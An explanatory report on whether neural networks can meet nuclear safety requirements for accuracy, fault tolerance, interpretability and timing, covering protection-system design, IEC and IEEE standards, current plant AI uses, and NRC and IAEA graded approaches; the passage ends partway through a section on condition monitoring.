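# Safety-critical requirements for AI in nuclear power: accuracy, fault tolerance, interpretability and real-time performance

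## What a nuclear plant asks of a safety component, and where machine learning enters

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split, a process called fission. Fission also leaves intensely radioactive material in the fuel, and much of nuclear engineering is about containing it. Plant staff use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples, to search documents, monitor pumps and inspect welds. Research groups have begun to try it on reactor control.

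A component that helps prevent a release of radioactivity must meet requirements that don't apply to most software. It must be accurate, withstand faults, be understandable to the people responsible for it, and respond in time. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether a neural network, the most widely used kind of machine-learning model, could meet all four requirements, and about what evidence would be enough to show that it does.

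### How a plant keeps a reactor safe

A safety function is something the plant must do to prevent or limit a release of radioactivity. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards set out three fundamental safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining the radioactive material. Heat removal remains necessary after the chain reaction has stopped, because fission products keep releasing heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full heat output, and a day later it produces about half a per cent. In a large reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, that is still 15 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour.

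The reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down automatically. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron level, coolant pressure, temperature and flow, and simple logic compares each reading with a fixed limit, called the setpoint. In a common type of reactor, crossing the limit cuts the current to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core. The rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power cut also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip, and an unnecessary one a spurious trip.

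Protection systems contain several parallel sets of sensors and logic, called channels, which vote. A typical system has four channels and trips the reactor when any two call for it. If each channel independently misses a real danger with probability *p*, the system misses it only when at least three channels fail, which has probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴. When *p* is one in a hundred, this is about four in a million. Voting also guards against spurious trips. If each channel wrongly calls for a trip with a small probability *q*, the probability that two do so together is about 6*q*². Both calculations assume that channels fail independently, so neither holds for a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail together for one shared reason.

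A system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to act when the plant needs it. Rather than rely on making that probability small in one system, designers use defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to harm. The IAEA's scheme has five levels. The first is sound design and careful operation, and the second is control systems that bring a drifting plant back to normal. The third is protection and emergency cooling for the accidents that the designers assumed. The fourth is measures for an accident that damages the core, and the fifth is the off-site emergency response. Ordinary power control and the reactor protection system are therefore on different levels, and if they are truly separate, the protection system can still act when the controller fails.

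### How rank sets the burden of proof

Plants contain thousands of instruments and programs, too many to prove all of them to the same standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, therefore sorts functions into categories in IEC 61226. Category A functions play a principal part in keeping a foreseen accident from becoming an unacceptable one, such as by tripping the reactor. Category B functions complement those in category A, and category C functions play an auxiliary or indirect part. A companion standard, IEC 61513, gives each system a safety class. A class 1 system may perform functions of any category, a class 2 system only those in B and C, and a class 3 system only those in C.

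The United States instead relies mainly on one distinction, whether equipment is "safety-related". Federal regulations apply that label if the plant relies on the equipment, during and after the accidents assumed in the design, to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit serious radiation exposure beyond the site.

A system's safety class determines how much its designer must prove. For the top class, the designer must show that the function survives any single failure, that the hardware withstands earthquakes and accident conditions, and that an independent team has checked the software. Software in this class has a separate, stricter standard. An office program outside the classification needs little more than ordinary commercial quality.

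The safety category applies to the function, regardless of the technology that performs it. A neural network that estimates bearing wear for a maintenance planner may fall outside the classification scheme, but the same network, with the same weights, would have to meet all the requirements of category A if it were wired to trip the reactor.

### How a trained network differs from written software

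A conventional trip rule might release the control rods if pressure exceeds 16.5 megapascals in two of four channels. A programmer writes that rule as code, so a reviewer can match each line to a sentence in the specification, and a tester knows to try values just below and just above the limit.

A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, which are set by training on examples. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant *b*, and applies a fixed operation, such as replacing any negative result with zero: *y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts with random weights. An algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many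 thousands of times.

A neural network's code consists of instructions for multiplying and adding, and the same code could run a network that finds cracks or one that predicts temperatures. The two networks differ in their weights. No line of code states what the network should do, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with the specification.

IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, explains that machine learning is attractive because, with enough data, training can find a good solution to a task that nobody could spell out fully enough for a programmer. It also warns that performance is likely to worsen as inputs depart from the training data. In deep networks, those with many layers, the internal logic becomes too obscure to monitor directly, so engineers must judge the model by its measured performance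 and other indirect methods. This may rule out deep networks wherever a regulator requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

These difficulties vary a good deal with the size of the model. The IAEA's example of a simple model is a linear regression that predicts a plant's heat losses from the temperature of its cooling water. An engineer can understand such a model at a glance. Large language models are far more complex, and most users cannot afford to train one from scratch. A plant that adapts somebody else's model has only limited knowledge of its training data.

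Lack of training data is a particular problem in the nuclear industry because serious faults are rare. The IAEA notes that nuclear datasets tend to be small. New reactor designs have no operating record. Developers can substitute simulations, artificially generated data or converted records from older plants, but a network trained on a simulator will reproduce the simulator's mistakes.

### The four requirements

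| Requirement | The assessor's question | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often, or by how much, is the output wrong in the conditions of use, and how certain is that figure? | Failures per demand, or error in physical units, with an uncertainty range |
| Fault tolerance | What happens to the output when a stated fault occurs? | The resulting state for each fault on the list, and the share of faults that end safely |
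| Interpretability | How much of the path from input to output can a competent reviewer reconstruct? | The share of sampled decisions that reviewers reconstruct correctly |
| Real-time performance | What is the longest time from input to action? | Milliseconds, in the worst case, on the hardware in use |

Accuracy is measured differently for estimates and decisions. An estimate of coolant temperature has an error in degrees. A decision about whether to trip the reactor can be wrong in two ways, and an assessor counts missed trips separately from spurious ones because their consequences are unequal. The single accuracy percentage that machine-learning developers often quote can hide the difference between them. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, a program that always answers "normal" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every fault.

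A fault-tolerance requirement can be tested only if it states which faults the component must tolerate, such as a sensor stuck at its last value, a flipped bit in memory or a message that fails to arrive. For each fault, the designer specifies a response, such as having the affected channel vote for a trip. A tester can then inject the fault and check that the response occurs.

Interpretability has the least settled measure, and the one in the table is a workable choice rather than an industry convention. A reviewer can reconstruct the pressure rule's whole decision from two numbers, but could replay every multiplication in a deep network and still be unable to explain its decision in terms of pumps, valves and pressures. An assessor needs that explanation because only it can be compared with what engineers know of the reactor.

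Real-time performance is measured from the change in the plant until the rods or valves move. If the accident analysis allows one second and the sensors and switchgear take 0.7, the network and the voting logic have 0.3 seconds between them. The relevant measure is the worst-case execution time, the longest the computation can take on the given hardware, rather than the average speed.

Showing that a component meets these requirements involves both verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification and the system serve the intended purpose in real use. For example, software that trips the reactor at exactly 16.5 megapascals, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if a better analysis shows that the reactor needed to trip at 16.0. In machine learning, a "validation set" is a set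 of examples held back from training and used to tune the model. A good score on those examples is useful evidence, but it falls well short of validation in the nuclear sense.

Neural networks are hard to verify because verification requires a specification. A trained inspector can work from the instruction "find the cracks", but nobody can turn it into an exact condition on thousands of ultrasonic readings.

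The results of all this work go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The main claim might be that the system will fail no more than once in every ten thousand times it is called on. Narrower claims support the main one, and tests, analyses and operating records support the narrower claims. Assessors look for any step in the argument that does not hold.

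### Where plants use AI in late 2026

Document assistants have spread fastest. The best known is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, built by the Californian company Atomic Canyon. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own oversight body, sponsors the project and the Electric Power Research Institute manages it, according to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026). The proposed design uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Austin presented the project to a symposium of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2026, with a notice that the output in every screenshot was unverified.

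Atomic Canyon released virtual assistants to the whole US nuclear fleet in August, after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one that uses regulations and technical reports to answer questions and another that finds relevant past events at other plants. A third, for troubleshooting, is in development. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC records. An earlier product from the company went into the Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024.

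Atomic Canyon describes the launch as a move into "everyday operational use", which refers to the staff's daily work but could be misread as operating the plant. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. It adds that the language models of Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn work under human supervision and are not involved in running the plant. According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, foresees no role for AI in operating decisions in either the short or the long term.

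Condition monitoring applies machine learning closer to the machinery. The IAEA reports that engineers at Egypt's second research reactor used neural networks to check the sensors of the core cooling system, training one network for each measured signal. A large gap between a network's output and the actual reading indicates a faulty sensor, and the monitoring system can then receive the network's estimate in place of the bad reading. This substitution matters because people then see a calculated value instead of a measured one.

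Plants also use machine learning for planning and paperwork. Operators of boiling water reactors use a machine-learning model to predict how much moisture the steam will carry towards the turbine, and plan fuel reloads accordingly. Several plants use AI to sort defect reports by severity.

Deep networks screen ultrasonic inspection data from welds and from the openings in the reactor vessel's upper head, and some of these tools have reached field trials. In one arrangement, the software marks suspicious regions and a human analyst makes the final decision. The IAEA presents this as a way to relieve people of long, monotonous reviews, which is a good argument because tired inspectors also miss flaws. However, an analyst who looks only at the marked regions can reject false alarms but will not see flaws that the network missed.

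The NRC has a provisional scale for such arrangements, which the IAEA adopts. At Levels 1 and 2, AI assists or augments human decisions. At Level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at Level 4 it decides without human intervention. The document assistants and screening tools above belong near the bottom of the scale, but they can still affect safety. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined an imaginary AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They considered whether its output could justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. Their caution was justified, because the case for the plant's safety would then rest partly on an advisory tool.

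### Experiments and proposals for reactor control

A few projects go further and let a learned component act on a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports a demonstration on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho through an automatic control loop that moved an auxiliary control rod. It then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, running in a simulation of the reactor's physics. Nobody on site moved the rod by hand. The learned model performed a control function, but the reactor's protection did not depend on it because the reactor's own safety controls could override it throughout. Small corrections at low power are also a less demanding test than controlling a commercial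 plant during a disturbance.

China's plans are much larger but much less advanced. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is a reactor concept from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the AI programme for it is separate. In a conventional reactor at steady power, each fission leads on average to exactly one more. ADANES would run below that point. If each fission leads on average to *k* more, with *k* less than 1, a neutron supplied from outside starts a chain that yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), neutrons in all. For an illustrative *k* of 0.97, the total is about 33. An accelerator supplies the outside neutrons by firing protons at a target, and without the beam the chain dies away. *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电* (叶 and 刁, 2026) therefore describes the accelerator as the master switch of the whole system, with passive air cooling to remove the remaining heat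 even in a total power failure.

The AI part, a road map called "AI for ADANES", dates from 17 July 2026. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists its five layers: shared data infrastructure, world models built on physics, control of the physical system, coordination of software agents, and continuous evolution. 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026) gives four intended uses: fast simulation for designers, control that keeps the beam steady over long periods, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety. Of these, beam control would act most directly on the machine. The continuous evolution layer looks the hardest to reconcile with safety classification, because the evidence used to approve a component gradually becomes less applicable if the component keeps changing after approval.

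He Yuan, technical director of ADANES, presents the road map as an attempt to reconcile the opacity of AI with the industry's strict safety requirements. This fits the facts better than the claim by 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, that it has already resolved the conflict. The institute announced a plan and an alliance of research bodies and companies, but no test results or safety class for any of the layers, and 叶 and 刁 give 2028 as the expected completion date of the test platform.

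None of the systems described here performs a category A function, and there appears to be no public example in any country of a learned component that does. One could still exist, since a small learned element inside a supplier's instrument could easily escape public notice, and no regulator appears to have confirmed that there are none.

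## The view that neural networks should stay out of the most critical functions

The most cautious view is that no current method can show that a neural network meets the requirements for a category A function, so plants should keep using written logic there. A network might give the right answer in every test and still be unacceptable, because the software standards require an unbroken chain of evidence from the plant's safety goals to the program's instructions, and training leaves a gap in that chain.

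### What the standards require

IEC 61513 covers whole instrumentation and control systems, and IEC 60880 covers the software that performs category A functions. The first edition of IEC 60880 was published in 1986 to apply to computers the principles engineers had used for hard-wired circuits. The second edition (IEC, 2006) is based on top-down design, modularity, verification of each phase, and auditable documents. According to the standard, this strictness is necessary because a plant often needs its safety software only in an emergency. Daily use will therefore not expose the software's mistakes, so engineers must validate it fully before it enters service.

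The third edition of IEC 61513, which IEC (2026) published in June, stresses the need for complete and precise requirements derived from the plant's safety goals. Its list of significant changes does not mention AI. According to *Research Directions on AI and Nuclear*, a 2024 conference paper by Cancila, Daniel and colleagues from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), both standards also require proof of accuracy, safety margins, uncertainty, response time and execution time. Software in the top safety class must also be simple and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output within a known time.

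The United States has its own standards, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 sets criteria for whole safety systems, and federal regulations have long made it binding. The designer must document each monitored variable and its analytical limit, which is the value by which the accident analysis assumes protection acts. As far as practical, the inputs must be direct measurements of those variables, so a value that a neural network infers from other signals is harder to justify. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for programmable digital devices, such as control over development tools and independent verification. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in 2023, endorses the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2 with some exceptions. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable method, so an applicant may propose another.

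US rules do not exempt AI from any of this. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the framework does not explicitly address AI, but concluded that an AI system must meet the ordinary requirements for instrumentation and control because it runs on a digital platform. American and international rules are becoming more alike. A joint IEC/IEEE revision of IEC 60880 reached the final approval stage in January 2026, and IEC (2026) presents it as acceptable for software in the IEEE's top class of safety equipment. The revision reflects advances in software engineering since 2006, but its stated aims do not mention AI.

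### Tracing a trip threshold

For example, if a reactor must trip when pressure exceeds 16.5 megapascals, the chain of evidence starts with a numbered requirement in the specification that states this limit. A design document assigns the requirement to one module, which contains a single comparison, pressure > 16.5. The test plan cites the same requirement for its tests at 16.4 and 16.6 megapascals. An assessor can follow the chain forwards to check that the programmer left nothing out, and backwards to check that the programmer added nothing.

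Suppose a supplier trains a network to make the same decision. The smallest possible network has one unit and one input, the pressure *p*, and signals a trip when *wp* + *b* is greater than zero. Its threshold is −*b*/*w*, which an assessor can still calculate by hand. If training ends with *w* = 2 and *b* = −33, the threshold is 16.5.

The rule becomes more complicated if the supplier adds a second input, the coolant temperature *T* in degrees Celsius. Suppose training then produces the rule 2*p* + 0.01*T* − 36 > 0. The pressure threshold is now 18 − 0.005*T* megapascals, which is 16.5 at 300 degrees but 16.6 at 280, so the cooler plant trips slightly late. Nobody specified that dependence, which came from a correlation in the training examples.

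A more realistic network might take four inputs (pressure, temperature, flow and neutron level) and have one layer of 50 units. It has 301 weights and constants, and 16.5 need not be among them. Each unit is either active or at zero, and each combination of active units has its own formula for the threshold. There can be 251,176 such combinations. The network still has a pressure threshold for any given temperature, flow and neutron level, but together these thresholds form a surface made of many flat pieces, and no single piece corresponds to a requirement.

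### Where the chain breaks, and where it holds

The first problem is the specification. *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international technical report on AI and safety, explains that the choice of training data replaces a formal specification, so there are no individual statements to trace the network's behaviour to.

A supplier could correctly answer that the pressure rule does have a specification, but a plant with such a rule doesn't need the network. A network is attractive where nobody can write the rule down, and an assessor then has nothing to check it against. This is probably the best argument for exclusion, but there is an important exception for networks that imitate a simulation. Cancila and colleagues describe one that imitates a slow simulation of heat and flow to give a rapid answer. The simulation itself must be right, but it serves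 as the specification, and engineers can compare the network with it at as many points as they like.

Traceability also fails, most clearly when the limit has to change. A programmer can lower the written limit from 16.5 to 16.0 by editing one number, and a reviewer can compare the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. Lowering the network's threshold requires the supplier to change the examples and train again, which can alter all 301 numbers. The technical report describes the same problem with hazards, where data added to reduce one risk can disturb the measures against another, so engineers cannot test each measure separately.

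An annex to the report nevertheless marks traceability from requirements to design as applicable to AI, which seems to conflict with the main text. The two are consistent only if the trace goes from the requirement to the training and test data and no further. An assessor could confirm that the data include many pressures near 16.5, but could not identify the weights that resulted.

Verifying each phase is also harder, because it relies partly on tests that match the structure of the code. For the written rule, a tester can require that both outcomes of the comparison be run, which takes at least two inputs. A network's code typically has no such branches, so a single input can run every line. Full coverage, which is hard to achieve in ordinary software and counts as evidence there, is therefore very weak evidence for a network. According to the annex, coding standards are workable for the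 libraries that run a network but very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole application. Researchers have had more success with proofs for small networks.

The demand for proven accuracy and margins is hard to meet in the calculation that sets the trip at 16.5 megapascals. Suppose the analytical limit is 17.0. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 and the electronics by 0.4, and the two errors are random and independent, they combine as √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the designer sets the trip at 16.5. A network adds its own error. Because that error is the same every time the same input occurs, the cautious course is to subtract its largest value in full. If that value were 0.2, the trip would move down to 16.3, and the plant would have less room to operate.

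A supplier would struggle to justify the 0.2. Cancila and colleagues list several ways to estimate a network's uncertainty and report that none is generally accepted. Protection systems exist to handle abnormal conditions, but researchers check the estimates mostly against test data, so it is unclear how well they hold in abnormal conditions that nobody foresaw.

The other requirements give weaker grounds for excluding neural networks. A trained network with fixed weights is strictly deterministic, so the same reading always gives the same answer, though the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that such systems still seem unpredictable. Timing is also less of an obstacle, because a plain network performs the same multiplications for every input, and the report treats worst-case execution time analysis as applicable to AI.

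The one-unit network is as simple as the written rule. The network with 301 numbers is more complex, but still tiny compared with one that processes images. Size also affects robustness. The best-known weakness of networks is that a tiny change to the input can reverse the answer, which Cancila and colleagues attribute to inputs with very many values, such as the pixels of a picture. In a trip network with four inputs, there are far fewer directions in which a small change could cause an error. The case for excluding large networks is therefore much stronger than the case for excluding small ones.

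### What the general safety standards say about AI

Outside the nuclear industry, IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Part 3 of the standard rates software techniques for each level. Its table on software architecture gives "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" no rating for or against at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

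The entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults, but *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, presents it as advice against AI in general above SIL 1. The post also quotes another part of the standard, which calls AI "very efficient" at supporting supervisory actions in diverse channels. That passage is about rule-based programs, since it says that their rules can be checked against the specification, and a neural network has no such rules.

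A "not recommended" rating is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a Norwegian university text, that it means strong advice against a technique, and that a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice. Standards writers have also put the entry under review, and in the nuclear sector IEC 60880 replaces this part of IEC 61508. The missing specification is a stronger argument for exclusion than this table.

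The technical report classifies AI more finely, by its use and by its technology. A network that decides whether to trip the reactor would fall under usage level A1, for AI that can make automatic decisions inside a safety system. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or Class III. The report allows Class II technology even at level A1, provided that all learning takes place before the system enters service. A supplier could reasonably argue for Class II if its network is small and can be compared with a simulation, but a large network with no reference for comparison looks much more like Class III.

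ISO and IEC are now developing requirements from the report in the TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the use of AI within safety-related functions. DIN, its German counterpart, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, on examples, is less advanced, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft in April 2026. General industry is thus writing conditions for using AI in safety functions, but the railway industry appears more hesitant. iTeh's *Railway Applications*, a summary of a railway software standard, mainly describes AI as an aid to development, for tasks such as drafting documents and ranking test cases.

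### What the nuclear committee has produced

IEC subcommittee SC 45A, which writes the nuclear standards, published its first document on AI, the technical report IEC TR 63468, in May 2023. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but it proposes a three-tier structure for future nuclear AI standards and a new working group to coordinate them (IEC, 2023). The report concentrates on uses unrelated to safety, on the grounds that the technology is still changing and regulators have not yet established a framework. It adds that this does not necessarily rule out safety uses where the technology and the regulations support them.

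One of the standards it called for is now under way. IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a technical specification on the explainability of AI in nuclear facilities, and says that deep learning's opacity restricts its adoption. But the specification's scope excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety, so it would not help a supplier who wanted to put a neural network in a protection system.

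Among the committee's other recent work, a 2025 standard on operator support systems comes closest to AI in the control room. Electrosuisse's *Jahresbericht 2025 TK 045* (2026), the annual report of the Swiss committee on nuclear instrumentation, lists the standard. Such systems advise people, who make the decision. More than three years after IEC TR 63468, the subcommittee does not appear to have published any requirements for a learned component in a category A function.

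### The reply that process is not safety

Opponents of exclusion can point out that these standards mostly govern how people make software and don't measure how often it fails. A team could follow every clause of IEC 60880 and still implement the wrong limit. A network might in principle fail less often than the written rule it replaced, and forbidding it would then make the plant less safe.

This objection has some support in the standards. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61508 restricts working methods so that systematic faults, which people build in by mistake, remain negligible compared with the target failure rate. Nobody has shown exactly how much each restriction reduces the failure rate. The IEC says that IEC 60880 deliberately emphasises principles over particular technologies, so that engineers can judge new techniques by those principles. The standard exists because the industry once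 judged computers this way, when they were new to protection systems.

Supporters of exclusion can reasonably answer that testing alone can rarely demonstrate the very low failure rates required of a protection system, so assessors rely heavily on evidence about how the software was developed. A supplier who sets that evidence aside must replace it with something else. The comparison with early computers is also inexact, because programmers could meet the old principles by writing short, plain programs, whereas a network's developer doesn't write the weights that determine its behavior. The objection to exclusion therefore succeeds against a permanent ban but doesn't show that any existing network deserves approval.

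### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Few who report the exclusion defend it as a lasting principle. Cancila and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, AI "is not currently allowed" in a nuclear plant. That fairly describes category A functions but is too broad for the plant as a whole. Muhlheim and colleagues had already described uses unrelated to safety, and a document assistant went into Diablo Canyon in the same year. Cancila's team at CEA does not want the exclusion to last. It expects AI and nuclear applications to converge in the near future, and recommends running AI in parallel or in combination with traditional techniques where safety is at stake.

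Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) take a similar position for general industry in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*. One of them works for TÜV Nord, which inspects and certifies safety equipment. They say that traditional requirements do not permit AI algorithms in safety circuits, but suggest that AI could reduce dangerous errors by making one channel different from another. Most of their paper covers how to assess the integrity level an AI system could reach.

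SC 45A's position is also provisional, because it excludes safety systems from its AI documents without ruling out AI in those systems. Atomic Canyon's chief executive more firmly rules out AI for operating decisions, but the company sells document assistants, so it gives up little by taking that position.

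## The view that requirements should rise with the consequences of failure

Keeping neural networks out of category A functions settles only a few of the cases regulators expect to see. Most proposals concern monitoring, maintenance and advice, where a mistake may cost money or weaken safety slowly. Supporters of a graded approach think existing rules can allow AI in these uses, and perhaps later in more important ones, if scrutiny rises with the harm a failure could do and with how much the AI decides on its own. Autonomy is the new criterion, since safety classes already grade ordinary equipment by the consequences of failure.

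### Consequence and autonomy

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC set out this approach together in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is a non-binding statement of principles. It places AI systems on a chart with four regions and two axes, the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy.

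In region one, a failure would have little or no effect on safety and people use the output as advice, so developers may have more flexibility. In region two, a failure would still have little effect on safety, but the machine acts largely by itself and people have less time to step in. In region three, a failure could significantly affect safety, but people can check the output before using it, as with a tool that helps to design a safety system. In region four, a failure could be serious and nobody can check the output in a reasonable time. The regulators' example is an AI-optimised control or protection algorithm. Such a system must either work properly or have a more robust system as a backup.

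The time available for checking therefore matters a great deal. A network that suggests a new trip setpoint to an engineer with a week to recalculate it belongs in region three. If the same network changed the setpoint itself during a disturbance, it would belong in region four. The first classification assumes that the engineer does the calculation. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system that is usually right, and a region three system with an inattentive reviewer is nearly as risky as one in region four.

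The significance of a failure can also be hard to judge. The regulators describe an AI system that studies maintenance records from a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the maintenance. The turbine is not a safety system, but less maintenance could mean more turbine trips, and these can lead to reactor trips. If an unchanged reactor protection system has to act twice a year instead of once, the expected number of times it fails to act also doubles.

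Grading can also favour AI. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. The regulators suggest that the risk of an AI-driven machine damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the workers. But they expect the consequences of some failures to be so severe that an applicant would find it very hard to justify using AI.

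The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of May 2023 gives a provisional scale of autonomy that is finer than this chart. The IAEA also uses this scale.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People or conventional automation | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | A person, assisted by a machine | Helps with optimisation, guidance or business tasks that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
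| 2: Collaboration | A person, with recommendations from a machine | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a person | Makes decisions and conducts operations that could affect safety |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on people |

The scale partly mixes autonomy with consequence, since Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect safety. The later chart improves on this by separating the two.

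The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation. Today's reactor protection systems are automatic because they follow rules written in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines both when the system acts and what it does. A network trained to trip the reactor fits neither description neatly, because training would determine when it acts, but the designer would have fixed what it does. In practice it would belong near the top of the scale, since the rods have to drop before anyone could intervene.

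### What the NRC found in its own rules

Grading within existing rules works only if those rules allow the use of AI. The NRC began to check this in June 2023, and the Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, analysed the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave adequate help in evaluating AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories.

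Five of the categories concern people. Many guides imply that a person performs some action, and those in the largest category imply the same about periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Guides on radiation safety imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. Guides on training and human factors leave open what operators should learn if AI takes over some of their work. Guides on control room habitability aim to give operators clean air and low radiation, but might need to focus on protecting equipment if a plant ran itself.

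The other three categories concern evidence. The analysts generally found the guidance on special computations insufficient to evaluate an AI method. Guides to testing before a plant starts up list the systems to test, and these lists may omit AI. Guides on safety-related software were as adequate for AI as for other software, but might need additions.

The regulations themselves presented fewer obstacles. Most require an action to be completed but do not specify that a person must do it, and most leave the method of calculation open. For emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to crack growth), however, they call for models based on physics. The NRC concludes that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI but needs clarification in some areas. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented much of this work, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough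 to adapt", as reported in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a regulation can allow a neural network without giving a reviewer any way to judge one. Under the software guides, for example, an applicant may be free to submit a network but still be unable to trace its weights to a requirement.

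The analysts recommended new guidance on training data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of computations. They also suggested running a pilot programme and looking at other federal agencies. Lamb, in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models.

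An NRC working group then considered how to issue such guidance. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported that the group had discussed nine options and preferred five, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide on AI. The four it liked least were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. It recommended starting with topics that AI will affect soonest, such as online monitoring, and letting each subject area choose the type of document that suits it. In November 2026 the NRC still described the gap analysis as a foundation for future work, and it does not appear to have issued a general regulatory guide on AI.

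### Grading the monitoring of equipment

The NRC has developed graded requirements furthest for condition monitoring. Plants traditionally test important pumps and valves at fixed intervals. Advanced condition monitoring instead uses live sensor data and a model to judge whether the equipment is in good condition. The model can be anything from a simple threshold to a neural network.

Reactor developers want to use such monitoring to meet testing requirements. TerraPower, which is building a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, told a meeting in May 2026 that its main safety-related components are air-operated valves. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), the company plans to monitor these valves continuously to meet two engineering codes, and hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one place. The model would only advise maintenance engineers, but if it missed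 a fault, a valve might fail to move when needed.

The NRC explored how to review these schemes in a February 2026 report on what it calls a risk-informed graded approach. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists the approach's four factors for deciding how much scrutiny a scheme needs.

The first is the importance of the equipment. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, defines four classes based on whether equipment is formally safety-related and whether it contributes significantly to safety. RISC-1 equipment meets both criteria, RISC-2 only the second, RISC-3 only the first, and RISC-4 neither. Plants that use the regulation sort their equipment partly by probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are, and NRC inspectors check that the plants follow the approved process.

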